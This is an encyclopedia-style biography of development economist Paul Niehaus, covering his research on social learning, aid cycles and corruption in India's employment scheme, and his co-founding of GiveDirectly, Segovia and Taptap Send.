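# Paul Niehaus: Economist and Co-founder of GiveDirectly

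## Education, academic posts and present roles

Paul Niehaus is a development economist at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), and one of the four founders of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money directly to people in extreme poverty (below the World Bank's international poverty line). By August 2026 GiveDirectly had delivered more than $1 billion to over 2 million people, according to *Excitement and horror* (Coulter, 2026), an interview with Niehaus for Durham University's student newspaper. He also co-founded two payments companies, Segovia and Taptap Send. Like the charity's work, his research is mostly about how to get money and benefits to poor people on a large scale, and what happens once people receive them.

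Four terms come up throughout that work. An unconditional cash transfer is money that a government or charity gives to a person or household with no conditions on how they spend it or what they do. In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), researchers assign people or places to a programme by chance, so they can attribute later differences to the programme. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its own policies, such as paying the right people in full and on time. Mobile money is a mobile phone account for receiving, storing and sending money without a bank branch.

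### Harvard and San Diego

Niehaus grew up in Massachusetts and arrived at Harvard undecided between engineering and economics. He told Coulter that he chose economics because it looked like a toolkit for thinking rigorously about a very broad range of social problems. Outside class he read Amartya Sen and other development economists. He also kept up mathematics because he believed that "one should go as far with math as one could", as he put it in the *Alumni profile* from Harvard's engineering school, SEAS. He took his A.B. in 2004 with a dual concentration in applied mathematics and economics, then went directly into Harvard's economics PhD programme, where Sendhil Mullainathan was his adviser, and finished in 2009. As a graduate student he also met Michael Faye, Jeremy Shapiro and Rohit Wanchoo, with whom he later founded GiveDirectly.

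In 2003 a group of economists founded the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research centre at MIT that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. Its founders won the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for this work, according to J-PAL's *Learn more about the Science for Progress Initiative*. Niehaus remembers the excitement at nearby Harvard, where he was a student, over the idea that economists could learn what they needed to know by running controlled experiments. Much of his later research uses such experiments.

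UCSD hired him as an assistant professor in 2009 and appointed him to the Chancellor's Associates Endowed Chair in Economics in 2022. His first two papers in leading journals, a mathematical model of how people share knowledge and a study of aid flows around elections, were not experiments.

### Filtered social learning

Niehaus began *Filtered Social Learning* as a student, with a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. The paper examines when people who want to help each other will still pass on too little of what they know. He presented a version of it, *Filtered Social Learning, with an Application to Productivity Growth*, at a University of Wisconsin seminar in February 2009, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper in 2011.

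Fieldwork had already shown that people pass on only part of what they know. Niehaus cites a 1972 study by Sinha and Mehta of "contact farmers" who had received information about irrigation techniques. Other farmers learned, on average, 28% of it from talking with them. Some of that loss is sensible, since explaining takes time and effort. Niehaus wanted to know when the loss is larger than it should be.

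His model treats knowledge as a list of separate units, each of which a person either has or lacks. One unit might be knowing how to work out fractions, another knowing how to recognise insect eggs. Everyone places the same value, *V*(*k*), on a given stock of knowledge *k*, and knowing more never makes anyone worse off. People face the same situation one after another. Each starts with some knowledge of her own, talks to one person who went before her, and then acts. Each unit of knowledge has a fixed cost of explanation, and Niehaus writes these costs as a vector *c*. If the learner starts the conversation with knowledge *k₀*, the pair choose her final knowledge *k*, from what the two of them know between them, to maximise

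*V*(*k*) − *c* · (*k* − *k₀*).

The second term is the total cost of everything that one passes to the other. Niehaus calls this choice filtering. The model generously assumes that nobody lies, shows off or holds back out of self-interest. The pair ignore only the people the learner will talk to later, so any inefficiency in the model must come from that omission.

Whether there is any depends on how the units of knowledge relate to each other. If they are independent, a unit is worth the same to anyone who lacks it, whatever else that person knows. The choice that is best for the pair is then also best for society.

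Things are different when one unit can substitute for another. Suppose, for example, that a buyer knows a shop with a price of $10, her friend knows one with a price of $9, and explaining where the cheaper shop is takes $2 worth of effort. She won't bother to learn about it, because she would save only $1. If the next buyer knows of no shop and asks her, he hears only about the $10 one. Each later buyer may lose a dollar this way. But the loss is small, since it can't exceed the value of the effort the explanation would have taken, and it disappears once explaining takes less than a dollar's worth of effort.

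Complementary knowledge can fail to spread through conversation. Suppose a new crop needs both a seed treatment and a planting schedule, and neither is useful alone. A farmer who knows nothing about the crop has no reason to learn the seed treatment from a neighbour who knows only that. If he then talks to a farmer who knows the planting schedule, he can't pass on the seed treatment that would make it useful. Making conversation easier doesn't solve this, because the first farmer still has no use for the seed treatment alone.

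Governments pay for roads, telephones and language teaching partly because these make it easier for people to learn from each other. Niehaus's answer to whether this spending corrects the inefficiency is "maybe". It does if it lowers costs far enough and the knowledge is substitutable, but new technologies usually need several complementary skills at once, and teaching one of those skills may do more. In his example, numeracy makes a new farming technique more valuable to people who are numerate, which gives them a reason to learn it and then pass it on. The total benefit to the community from teaching numeracy rises more than proportionally as more people become numerate, though some farmers never adopt the technique.

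He also showed that a community can get stuck with the worse of two technologies, because as people learn more about one, they have less reason to talk about the other. He cites a study of 25 Korean villages in which the women of each village tended to settle on one method of birth control, with the pill favored in some villages, the IUD in others and vasectomy in still others. Economists already had explanations for this lock-in, such as uncertainty about which option is better, but Niehaus proved that it can happen without any uncertainty.

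The paper shows theoretically why well-meaning people can share too little knowledge. It can't measure how much of the slow spread of useful techniques comes from filtering and how much from other causes, such as lack of credit. It also assumes that everyone values knowledge alike, which Niehaus acknowledges is a strong assumption for farming, where people with different land need to learn different things.

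### Political aid cycles

In *Political Aid Cycles*, published in the *American Economic Review*, Michael Faye and Niehaus (2012) tested whether donor countries use bilateral aid (aid from one country to another) to influence elections in developing countries. They measured political alignment by how closely a recipient's votes at the United Nations matched the donor's, a method that Hlavac (2014) traces to earlier work by Alesina and Dollar. They found that governments closely aligned with a donor receive more aid from it in election years, and that less aligned governments receive less.

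Three further results make it harder to argue that aid rises in election years for innocent reasons, such as governments asking for more money when an election is near. The pattern holds only for competitive elections, and as Hlavac observes, a donor has little reason to spend money helping a friend who is certain to win anyway. It is absent from American aid to organisations outside government, although a general election-year need in the country would presumably increase that aid too. And it depends on the relationship between the particular donor and recipient, not on characteristics of the incumbent, so it isn't just that donors all favour a certain type of leader.

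I would still call this strong circumstantial evidence, since it infers what donors want from when they pay.

Dreher, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that aid has no effect on the incumbent's vote share on average, but that it raises support for incumbents in weakly governed places and lowers it in better governed ones.

Niehaus has continued to work occasionally on learning and motives. His publication list at UC San Diego includes a 2022 paper in *Management Science* on whether people bias what they learn to protect their self-image, and *A theory of good intentions*, which is about why altruistic behaviour isn't more effective. But since 2013 most of his papers have been about public programmes in India and cash transfers.

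### Experiments on science funding

A smaller part of his work applies the experimental method to science itself. In November 2022 J-PAL launched the Science for Progress Initiative, which pays for randomised trials of ways to fund and support research. Niehaus chairs it with Heidi Williams, an economist who studies innovation. He has also argued for this kind of research in two articles, *Developing the science of science* in the magazine *Works in Progress* (December 2022) and *To speed scientific progress, understand how science policy works* in *Nature* (August 2023).

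In their launch essay for J-PAL, Niehaus and Williams write that governments and philanthropies spend heavily on research because everyone benefits from it, but have little systematic evidence on how to spend the money well. Funders must decide how much weight to give a proposal and how much to give the proposer's track record, and how to benefit from expert review without losing ideas that the experts dislike. Niehaus and Williams want funders to answer such questions by experiment. A grant agency might, for instance, let peer reviewers choose some projects and individual programme managers choose others, then compare the resulting science.

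J-PAL's press release cites, as a reason for urgency, a rise in the average age of principal investigators funded by the US National Institutes of Health, from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008. The rise suggests that young scientists find it harder to get started. Funders have become willing to try new rules in response, but a funder that changes its rules for everyone at once has no comparison group, so it will not learn whether the change helped. Williams compares the initiative to the trials that show whether new medicines work.

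The comparison with medicine seems a little optimistic. A drug trial usually has an agreed outcome and a date for measuring it, while a research project's value may take decades to appear, and scientists may disagree about it even then. The argument for building in a comparison still holds, but the trials will probably have to rely on early and imperfect measures of good science.

Good Ventures' *Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab* (2022) records a two-year grant of $649,176 to support the Science for Progress Initiative, which Schmidt Futures and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation also funded. Under J-PAL's *Science for Progress Initiative (SfPI) Rolling Request for Proposals (RFP)*, researchers can apply for up to $500,000 for a full trial, $75,000 for a pilot and $10,000 for travel and preparation. When the initiative launched, Niehaus, Williams and several colleagues were also planning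 a large survey of management practices in American biomedical laboratories. J-PAL's *Science for Progress Initiative* still listed Niehaus and Williams as co-chairs in March 2026, and the call for proposals was open. The initiative works with the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank where Niehaus is a non-resident senior fellow.

### Posts and honours in late 2026

Niehaus is a full professor at UC San Diego, where the economics department's faculty page, *Paul Niehaus*, gives his title as Professor and Chancellor's Associates Endowed Chair in Economics. He is also an affiliated faculty member of the university's School of Global Policy and Strategy. He is an affiliate of J-PAL, the National Bureau of Economic Research, the Bureau for Research and Economic Analysis of Development, and the Center for Effective Global Action.

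Niehaus is a co-founder, former president and current director of GiveDirectly, according to his UC San Diego biography as of July 2026. Nick Allardice, a former head of the petition site Change.org, became president and chief executive in 2024 (GiveDirectly, 2024). Aly Jeddy is chairman and Michael Faye is executive chair. Niehaus's biography describes his directorships of Segovia and Taptap Send in the past tense.

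Many institutions have left old biographies of Niehaus online, so readers will find different titles for him elsewhere. IFP's biography lists him as an associate professor and GiveDirectly's president. The one at Stanford's King Center on Global Development, from his time as a visiting scholar, lists him as an associate professor and GiveDirectly's chairman. J-PAL's lists his GiveDirectly role correctly but calls him an associate professor directly above the line about his endowed chair. In January 2026, even GiveDirectly's own board page called him chairman in a paragraph under the heading "Director".

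His main academic honour is the Econometric Society's 2024 Frisch Medal, awarded for a study of how cash transfers affected a rural economy in Kenya. The medal recognises the best applied paper published in the society's journal *Econometrica* over the previous four calendar years. He and Sandip Sukhtankar won a best-paper prize from the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in 2014 for work on corruption. Niehaus has also held a Sloan Fellowship. *Foreign Policy* magazine named him one of its 100 leading global thinkers in 2013, and the news site Vox later put him on its "Future Perfect 50" list.

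## GiveDirectly, Segovia and Taptap Send

### How GiveDirectly began

GiveDirectly began as a private giving circle. Niehaus, Faye, Shapiro and Wanchoo, then graduate students at Harvard and MIT, wanted to give some of their own money to poor people. Niehaus wrote in a 2013 guest post on a World Bank blog that it was "mostly hypothetical future money, at that point". They looked for a charity that would simply hand the money over but found none.

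In *Money for nothing*, an essay from April 2026, Niehaus recalls that the founders had some reason to think the idea would work. Trials of government cash programmes in South and Central America had found that poor families mostly spent the money sensibly, and mobile money made it cheap to pay people in remote places. After talking to existing charities, the founders were convinced that none would offer the service, because it would compete with their own programmes.

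Published accounts date the charity to 2008, 2009, 2011 or 2012. The friends started in 2008, according to Kiderra's *No Strings Attached*, a UC San Diego news story from December 2013. The paper on the charity's first trial gives 2009, and GiveDirectly counts its recipients from that year, so 2009 is probably when the circle became a formal organisation. It opened to public donations in 2011 and began paying households in Kenya the same year. GiveDirectly had already been paying households for months by 2012, when some accounts say the founders formalised the circle. The charity grew that year. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, named it a top charity in November, and Google gave it $2.4 million in December.

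### How a transfer reaches a household

GiveDirectly's main programme sends about $1,000 to each household in poor villages in Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda. According to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), staff choose regions mainly by poverty rate, using government surveys. They also need the government's permission and a working phone network, and they avoid places that already receive a lot of aid.

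GiveDirectly's field officers hold a meeting in each village to explain that the money comes once and without conditions. They then go door to door, checking households against a list from local leaders. Nearly every household with a permanent adult resident qualifies, and about 0.2% refuse. In its early years, GiveDirectly paid only households with thatched roofs, a rough sign of poverty that anyone could check, but since 2017 it has moved towards paying whole villages.

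Recipients register for a mobile money account, which usually requires an identity document. Anyone without a phone can get one from GiveDirectly, which deducts the price from the transfer. About a month later GiveDirectly sends a "token" payment of 20–30% of the total, and the rest a month after that. Recipients can withdraw cash from local agents. Staff then phone every recipient to ask whether the money arrived, and an internal audit team rechecks a random subset and investigates complaints.

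In 2013 Niehaus reported that 92% of donated money reached recipients, with 5% spent on finding them and 3% on transfer fees. GiveWell's more recent figures range from 71% in Uganda to 85% in Rwanda. Niehaus and GiveWell may count overheads differently, but the newer figures are a better guide to how much of a donation reaches recipients now.

GiveDirectly usually pays a lump sum, either all at once or in a few large instalments. Niehaus gives three reasons. People near the poverty line find it hard to save the large amounts needed for many useful purchases, such as a metal roof or business equipment. Recipients also tend to earn a higher return by investing the money than GiveDirectly would by leaving it in the bank, so paying it out slowly is wasteful. And when GiveDirectly asked people what they wanted, almost all chose lump sums, though he notes that this may just reflect the other two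 reasons. In one study, a sizeable minority asked to wait a month or more for the money, for instance until the building season.

### Fraud in eastern Congo

The procedure works only if the right person holds the SIM card that GiveDirectly sends the money to. Recipients normally register their cards with independent mobile money agents. In South Kivu, an eastern province of the Democratic Republic of Congo with considerable militia violence, the nearest agent was often a long and dangerous journey away, so GiveDirectly let its own staff register the cards.

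According to GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023), some of them used that exception to register cards in recipients' names, keep those cards, and put different ones in the recipients' phones. When payments began in late August 2022, the money went to the stolen cards, and outside agents and former employees helped move it on. The scheme ran for about five months because its leaders had recruited people in every department that should have caught it, including the auditors and the call centre.

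In January 2023 newly hired auditors noticed signs of fraud in a second Congolese programme that had not yet started paying, and GiveDirectly stopped both programmes. In June it estimated that about $900,000 had been taken from more than 1,700 families. By November its investigation had raised the estimate to just under $1.2 million and 1,900 families, and it had recovered only $11,500. The estimated loss was 0.8% of the $144 million GiveDirectly delivered worldwide in 2022.

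GiveDirectly replaced much of its Congolese staff, referred suspects to the authorities, separated its call centre more strictly from its field teams and opened an external whistleblowing line. It also required extra controls when staff registered SIM cards. Payments resumed in February 2024, starting with one pilot village. In September, GiveDirectly said all 5,191 families in the programme should be receiving money by December. It was also repaying the 1,900.

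A loss of 0.8% is modest by aid industry standards, but the families who lost the money waited more than a year for it. The New Humanitarian's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts* draws on interviews with 12 victims in late 2023. One of them, a mother of six, said that many people had borrowed money expecting to repay it from the transfer.

### The 248-fold calculation

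In *Money for nothing*, Niehaus sets out an economist's argument for giving cash to people in extreme poverty, based on the idea that an extra dollar matters more to someone with less money. He assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so doubling anyone's income adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether from $1 to $2 or from $100,000 to $200,000. An extra dollar is then worth 1/*c* to a person with an income of *c*.

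Niehaus compares someone at the $2.15-a-day poverty line with an average American full-time worker, who takes home about $170 a day. The ratio is 170 / 2.15, or about 79, which he rounds to 80. He then adjusts for prices. In the median low-income country a dollar, once exchanged, buys about 3.1 times as much as it does in the United States. Multiplying the two gives

80 × 3.1 = 248.

On these assumptions, a dollar does 248 times as much good after the transfer as before it.

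Niehaus's result depends heavily on the logarithm, which implies that an extra dollar is worth 1/*c* raised to a power of 1. A power of 0.5 would cut the ratio of 80 to about 9 and the final answer to 28, while a power of 1.5 would raise the final answer to about 2,200. Niehaus considers the logarithm conservative compared with the available measurements of wellbeing. Citing Amartya Sen, he adds that even those measurements may understate the gap, because rich and poor people both adapt to their circumstances. GiveWell's model also uses a logarithm, but it assumes this rather than testing it.

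The choice of people to compare matters less but still changes the result. The poverty line is per person, whereas an American wage often supports a family. If the worker shares the $170 with one other person, the result halves. The World Bank has since raised its line to $3 a day, in newer prices, which would reduce 248 to about 176.

Actual recipients live below the poverty line Niehaus uses. GiveWell estimates that they live on $1.79 a day in Kenya and $1.29 in Malawi, which raises the ratio of 80 to about 95 and 132. But its figures also imply a smaller price advantage, about 2.4 in Kenya and 2.9 in Malawi, and 16% of the money in each country is spent on delivery. Together, these figures give a ratio of roughly 190 for Kenya and 320 for Malawi.

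Even those figures are somewhat high, because the formula gives the value of one extra dollar and recipients get hundreds at once. GiveWell expects consumption in Malawi to rise by 79% in the first year, and under the logarithm a rise that large is worth about a quarter less than the formula implies. GiveWell takes off another 10% because it suspects that better-off recipients gain more. So the estimate holds up reasonably well for real recipients if one accepts the logarithm. But it only compares giving a dollar with keeping it, not with giving it to another charity.

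### The first trial

Most potential donors worried less about this arithmetic than about what recipients would do with the money. The founders decided to run an RCT, partly because they thought any charity that asks for donations should run one if it can. Harvard's ethics board delayed the trial for months out of concern that giving people money might harm them, and the founders had to argue that it would not before the trial could begin.

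Johannes Haushofer and Shapiro ran the trial in Rarieda, a district in western Kenya. They selected 120 villages and chose 60 of them at random. Within those 60, they assigned 503 households to receive money and 505 to receive nothing, and later surveyed 432 similar households in the other 60 villages. They also randomized whether the husband or the wife received the money, whether it came as a lump sum or in nine monthly payments, and whether the household got about $300 or $1,000.

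They surveyed the households about nine months after the first payments. In dollars adjusted for local prices, recipients spent $36 a month more on food and other non-durable goods than their neighbours, who spent $158. Their assets were worth $302 more than the comparison group's $495. Monthly revenue from farming and business rose by $16, but costs rose by $13, so they made little extra profit. Recipients reported being happier and less stressed, although levels of the stress hormone cortisol didn't fall on average. Spending on alcohol and tobacco did not rise measurably, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate increase. There were no large effects on health or education.

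Monthly payments improved food security more, while recipients of lump sums bought more durable goods. This fits Niehaus's point that poor people find it hard to save up for large purchases.

David McKenzie reviewed the results on the World Bank's blog in October 2013. He praised the design and the disclosure that Shapiro was a co-founder of the charity, but he worried that the main outcomes relied on what people told interviewers. Grateful recipients might exaggerate how well they were doing, and people who had received nothing might understate their spending in the hope of a transfer. Haushofer answered that people who wanted to please donors would presumably have exaggerated their spending on health and education too, and they hadn't.

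McKenzie also thought the trial tested too many variations with only about 500 recipient households. For instance, it could not rule out that paying women raised spending by 50% more than paying men, or by less than half as much. Because the survey came so soon after the transfers, it could show only short-term effects. Chris Blattman, an economist who has run cash experiments in Uganda, raised similar doubts about self-reporting and was disappointed by the lack of effects on health and education.

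Berk Özler later made a more technical criticism, also on the World Bank's blog. The headline results compared recipients with neighbours in the same village. If the transfers made those neighbours worse off, perhaps by pushing up prices, the comparison would overstate the benefit. Haushofer and Shapiro had found little sign of this in the short run, but the question became more important when they published three-year results. GiveWell interprets these as showing that recipients were consuming 9% more than households in villages without transfers, though the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers criticised GiveDirectly's short note on the results as too favourable. In *Our take on HS18, revisited* (2018), GiveDirectly accepted that it had done "a bad job" of describing the more negative interpretations.

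The trial therefore gives good evidence that recipients did not waste the money and were better off for some months, but much weaker evidence of a lasting escape from poverty.

### Cash as a benchmark

In his World Bank post, published shortly before the trial results came out, Niehaus called GiveDirectly "the index fund of charitable giving". An index fund buys the whole market cheaply, and an investor should want evidence before paying a manager who promises to beat it. Niehaus argued that other charities should likewise have to show that they do more good than handing over the money would. He didn't think cash should replace everything, since it won't produce a malaria vaccine or a working government.

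GiveWell has used cash as a benchmark, expressing the value of other programmes as multiples of its estimate for GiveDirectly. It ranked GiveDirectly second among its top charities in 2012 and first in December 2013. GiveWell (2013) valued the trial because earlier evidence mostly concerned smaller payments spread over longer periods, often with conditions. GiveDirectly remained a top charity until 2022, when GiveWell changed its criteria. GiveWell had come to think that other programmes, such as malaria prevention, did several times as much good per dollar, though its opinion of cash had not fallen. GiveDirectly (2024) notes that GiveWell had directed no funds to it since 2015.

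GiveWell then raised its estimate sharply, though the programme had hardly changed. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) put the programme at 2.6 times the old benchmark in Kenya and 3.8 times in Malawi, with the other three countries in between. The largest reason for the increase was benefits to people who received no transfers, which came from recipients spending their money at local businesses. GiveWell now thinks these benefits are 60–70% as large as those to recipients.

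Its main evidence is a large Kenyan trial that Niehaus co-authored. Taken at face value, the benefits to others would be about 180% of those to recipients. GiveWell discounted this figure heavily because the estimate was imprecise and four other studies of GiveDirectly's transfers had found no such benefit or a slight harm. GiveWell also asked about Niehaus's part in the research. GiveDirectly replied that other team members had led the writing and that the team had published its analysis plan in advance. GiveWell did not change its reading of the paper.

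GiveWell also factored in a preliminary finding that the transfers cut deaths among children under five by 46%. It halved this figure, partly because nobody could yet explain how cash would have such a large effect. Even at the full 46%, saving a life through GiveDirectly would cost around $100,000, compared with $3,000 to $5,500 through GiveWell's top charities, because GiveDirectly pays every household and few of them would otherwise lose a child.

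In November 2025 GiveWell recommended about $4.6 million for three GiveDirectly pilots, described in *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026). GiveWell still estimates that the standard programme is 3–4 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, below the 6 times it requires of programmes that raise incomes. One pilot adds grants to local businesses in Malawi, another concentrates on young adults in Mozambique, and the third combines cash with new footbridges in Uganda. GiveWell's best guesses for them are 6, 5 and 4 times the benchmark, respectively, so it is funding them mainly to learn which version might be worth expanding.

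Such comparisons depend on how the evaluator values different outcomes. In its 2024 model, GiveWell treated preventing a young child's death as 116 times as valuable as doubling one person's consumption for a year. In *Money for nothing*, Niehaus objects to evaluations that count only what funders want. He would like research on cash to show what recipients want as well. Many recipients spend the money on better housing, for example, which development economists often leave out of their measures because it is hard to value. Niehaus was surprised when the head of the housing charity Habitat for Humanity thanked him for drawing attention to housing. Recipients' preferences are a good reason to measure more outcomes, but a donor who cares most about preventing deaths still has strong reason to choose GiveWell's top charities.

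### Segovia

GiveDirectly delivered its billionth dollar in 2025, but the total is still small relative to the need. GiveWell calculates that GiveDirectly's large one-off transfers have reached at most 7.1% of extremely poor households in Rwanda and 3.3% in Kenya. In 2013, governments and aid agencies were already paying cash to around a billion people, often through systems that lost money to corruption and poor administration. Niehaus and Faye started a company to improve those systems.

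They announced Segovia in June 2014 with Chris Hughes, a Facebook co-founder and GiveDirectly board member. According to GiveWell's *Update on GiveDirectly* (2014), the for-profit company planned to sell software to governments in developing countries to run their cash transfer programmes. Niehaus continued to run GiveDirectly and joined Segovia's board, and the charity was to take a minority stake in the company, as the Council on Foreign Relations reported at the time.

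The arrangement created a conflict of interest because three of the charity's directors stood to profit if it bought from their company. GiveDirectly (2021) says it followed its conflict-of-interest policy when deciding on an agreement with Segovia and had outside lawyers review the process beforehand.

By February 2016 Segovia had broadened its market and was offering bulk payments to charities and companies as well as governments, according to Cheney's *New company from GiveDirectly founders aims to streamline payment systems* (2016). Its platform let an organisation pay many people across different mobile money networks. Organisations used it to pay refugees in Europe, Liberian communities recovering from Ebola and gig workers in East Africa, according to Flourish Ventures. The Global Innovation Fund invested $750,000, hoping Segovia would increase the money reaching poor recipients by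 20–30% by reducing theft and transfer costs.

In April 2019 the parent company of Crown Agents Bank, a British bank that specialises in payments to developing countries, announced it was buying Segovia's enterprise business and its payment gateway, the software that connects a payer to mobile money networks. The two firms had worked together since 2017, according to Financial IT's *Crown Agents Bank acquires Segovia to strengthen its frontier markets payment platform* (2019). The bank later used the gateway for payments into Nigeria.

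### Taptap Send

Taptap Send, launched in 2018, applies the same experience to remittances, the money that migrants send home. Customers send money from their phones directly to a relative's mobile money account. Faye is the chief executive, though some reports give Niehaus that title. In *Why we started Taptap Send*, written about a year into the Covid pandemic, Faye describes the company as the next step in a project with Niehaus. By his account, GiveDirectly made it cheaper for donors to move money into poor countries, Segovia made it cheaper for businesses, and Taptap Send makes it cheaper for individuals.

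Taptap Send charges no fee in most of the countries it serves. It does charge one in African countries that use the CFA franc, which Faye says is because the franc's exchange rate is fixed. This suggests that elsewhere the company makes its money on the exchange rate, by giving customers slightly less foreign currency than their money would buy at the market rate. A transfer with no fee can therefore still cost customers money, so they need to compare services by how much arrives. Faye says the company has committed to the United Nations target of reducing the cost of remittances to 3%.

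Early in the pandemic, Taptap Send raised $13.4 million in a round led by Canaan Partners and the technology investor Reid Hoffman. The World Bank was then predicting a steep fall in remittances, but lockdowns pushed people towards digital payments, and Taptap Send grew about fivefold over the rest of 2020. By the time Faye wrote, it had added seven markets since the investment, including Cameroon, Kenya and Morocco, and had begun accepting transfers from Canada.

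## Research on how Indian states deliver benefits

GiveDirectly can phone everyone it pays to check that the money arrived, but a government paying tens of millions of people has to rely on local officials, some of whom steal. Niehaus has studied this problem in India since graduate school, at first with Sandip Sukhtankar, now at the University of Virginia, and later also with Karthik Muralidharan, a colleague at UC San Diego. They like to study large reforms while a government is introducing them. "My teammates and I look for big turning points," Niehaus said in J-PAL's *Affiliate Spotlight*, meaning decisions that better evidence might improve.

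### How money leaks from the employment guarantee

Much of this work concerns the National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme (NREGS), which India launched in 2006 and extended to every rural district by April 2008. It promised each rural household 100 days of paid work a year. The scheme had no means test, because the government expected hard manual labour to put off anyone who didn't need the money. In 2013–14 its budget was $5.5 billion, or 7.9% of central government spending.

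*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) describes how the scheme paid people in Andhra Pradesh. A village official called a field assistant recorded who had worked. The state then released money through district and subdistrict offices to the workers' post office accounts. Many workers, especially those who couldn't read, left their passbooks with the field assistant, who withdrew their cash and handed it out. The field assistant could therefore both report the work and control the pay.

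Leakage is the share of officially disbursed money that never reaches the intended recipients. Suppose a worker has earned Rs 100, but the field assistant reports that she is owed Rs 150, gives her Rs 90 and keeps Rs 60. Leakage is then 60/150, or 40%. He took Rs 10 by underpaying her, which she may notice, and Rs 50 by over-reporting her work, which costs her nothing. Over-reporting is the more common kind of theft. At the extreme, officials claim wages for "ghosts" who don't exist, or for real people who did no work and don't know that anyone is using their names.

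Official records alone can't show any of this, so Niehaus and his co-authors compare them with the named workers' own accounts of what they did and received.

### The golden goose effect

Economists had long argued that good pay can make officials more honest, because they have more to lose if they are dismissed. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2013), in *Corruption Dynamics*, pointed out that the same logic applies to money an official expects to steal. An official who expects to steal a lot next year has a reason to be careful this year. They called this the golden goose effect, after the fable of the farmer who killed the goose that laid golden eggs. This work won their 2014 prize.

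In their model, an official decides how many days of work to invent. Each one brings in the daily wage, *w*, but makes it likelier that a superior will catch and remove him. Let *V* be the value to him of still having the job next period, *β* the weight he gives to the future, and *p* the extra risk of removal from one more invented day. This risk grows as he invents more, and he stops when

*w* = *β* × *p* × *V*.

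A temporary rise in the daily wage, *w*, makes the official steal more. A permanent rise also increases *V*, the value of keeping his job, because invented days will be worth more in future too, so his theft may rise or fall.

In May 2007, the state of Orissa (now Odisha) raised the scheme's daily wage for workers from Rs 55 to Rs 70, which made it possible to test this effect. The rise also increased how much an official could claim for an invented day of work. About 30% of projects paid piece rates instead, for example by the volume of earth moved, and those rates did not change. Officials running piece-rate projects could therefore gain no more from stealing than before, but they could expect to steal more on later daily-wage projects. If the golden goose effect was real, they should have stolen less from the piece-rate projects.

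Niehaus and Sukhtankar sampled 1,938 households from the official records for March to June 2007 and set out to interview them. Theft on piece-rate projects fell after the wage increase, both in absolute terms and relative to neighbouring Andhra Pradesh, where the wage had not changed. Over-reporting on daily-wage projects rose, but by less in villages with more upcoming daily-wage projects. Niehaus and Sukhtankar roughly estimate that the wage increase raised theft by 64% less than a temporary increase would have.

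The data show no consistent sign that good opportunities to steal in the past reduced theft, as they should have if officials were stealing less because they had already stolen enough. Some of the estimates are imprecise, though, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

In a companion paper, Niehaus and Sukhtankar found that workers gained little from the raise, and that even those who knew about it earned no more. The government spent $4.08 for every dollar that reached a worker before the raise and $5.03 afterwards, although other trends contributed to the change.

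The model also implies that permanent audits make a corrupt official's job less valuable to him, so he has less reason to protect it and may steal more from whatever the auditors don't check. A short trial of audits could therefore make them look more effective than they would be as a permanent policy. The Orissa data don't test this prediction.

### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

Andhra Pradesh tried to make benefits harder to steal. It took fingerprints from workers and pensioners and gave them "Smartcards" linked to new bank accounts. To collect money, a cardholder put the card into a reader, scanned the finger the machine specified, and got a printed receipt. The state also had banks and their contractors handle the cash instead of the post office and village officials. The banks and contractors hired local women to pay people in their own villages.

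The government let the researchers decide by lottery when each of 296 subdistricts would get the new system. The lottery put 112 in the first group and 45 in the last, which started more than two years later. The other 139 started in between, giving the researchers time to survey the first and last groups before the last one began. Those two groups covered about 19 million people.

After two years, only about half of payments in the first group went to people with cards. Muralidharan and colleagues compared the two groups anyway, so their results show what happened after the government decided to introduce the cards, including everything that went wrong. These are the main results for the employment scheme in 2012:

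| Outcome | Without Smartcards | Effect of the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Wait between work and pay | 34 days | 5.8 to 10 days shorter |
| Time spent collecting a payment | 112 minutes | 22 minutes shorter |
| Household's weekly earnings from the scheme | Rs 146 | Rs 35 (24%) higher |
| Households that did any work on the scheme | 42% | 7.1 percentage points higher |
| Leakage | 30.7% | 12.7 percentage points lower |

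Government spending did not change, so the extra earnings seem to have come from money officials had been stealing. Most of the improvement involved real people whose names officials had been using without giving them work or pay. Once these people had cards, officials could no longer collect their wages unnoticed, and many officials seem to have responded by giving them actual work. Ghost workers, who existed only on paper, did not become significantly less common, probably because the state continued to pay people without cards.

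The leakage percentages are less certain than the rise in earnings. Households had an average of 1.9 job cards, so the researchers scaled up the official payments before comparing them with what a household received. If the Smartcards had no effect on leakage, a difference this large would still turn up by chance about 11% of the time.

People in villages that had switched systems got paid faster whether or not they had a card, but leakage fell only among cardholders. This suggests that the new payment agents reduced delays and fingerprint checks reduced theft. But the lottery didn't determine who got a card within a village, so this part of the evidence is weaker.

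The new system cost about $4 million a year for the employment scheme in the study districts. The researchers valued the time it saved workers at $4.5 million and the reduction in leakage at $38.5 million. Ninety percent of workers who had used or enrolled for the cards preferred the new system. The state still nearly scrapped it in 2013, because local officials who were losing money passed on mostly bad stories about it to political leaders. The study's results helped persuade the government to keep it.

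### Wages outside the scheme

A better-run public employment scheme can also raise wages in private jobs, because private employers have to compete with it for workers. Economists call the resulting changes in wages, prices and incomes across a local economy general equilibrium effects. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) used the randomised rollout to measure these effects in *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs*.

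The reform raised the earnings of households in the scheme by 14% and reduced poverty by 26%. Work outside the scheme accounted for 86% of the extra income, as private employers paid higher wages and hired more people.

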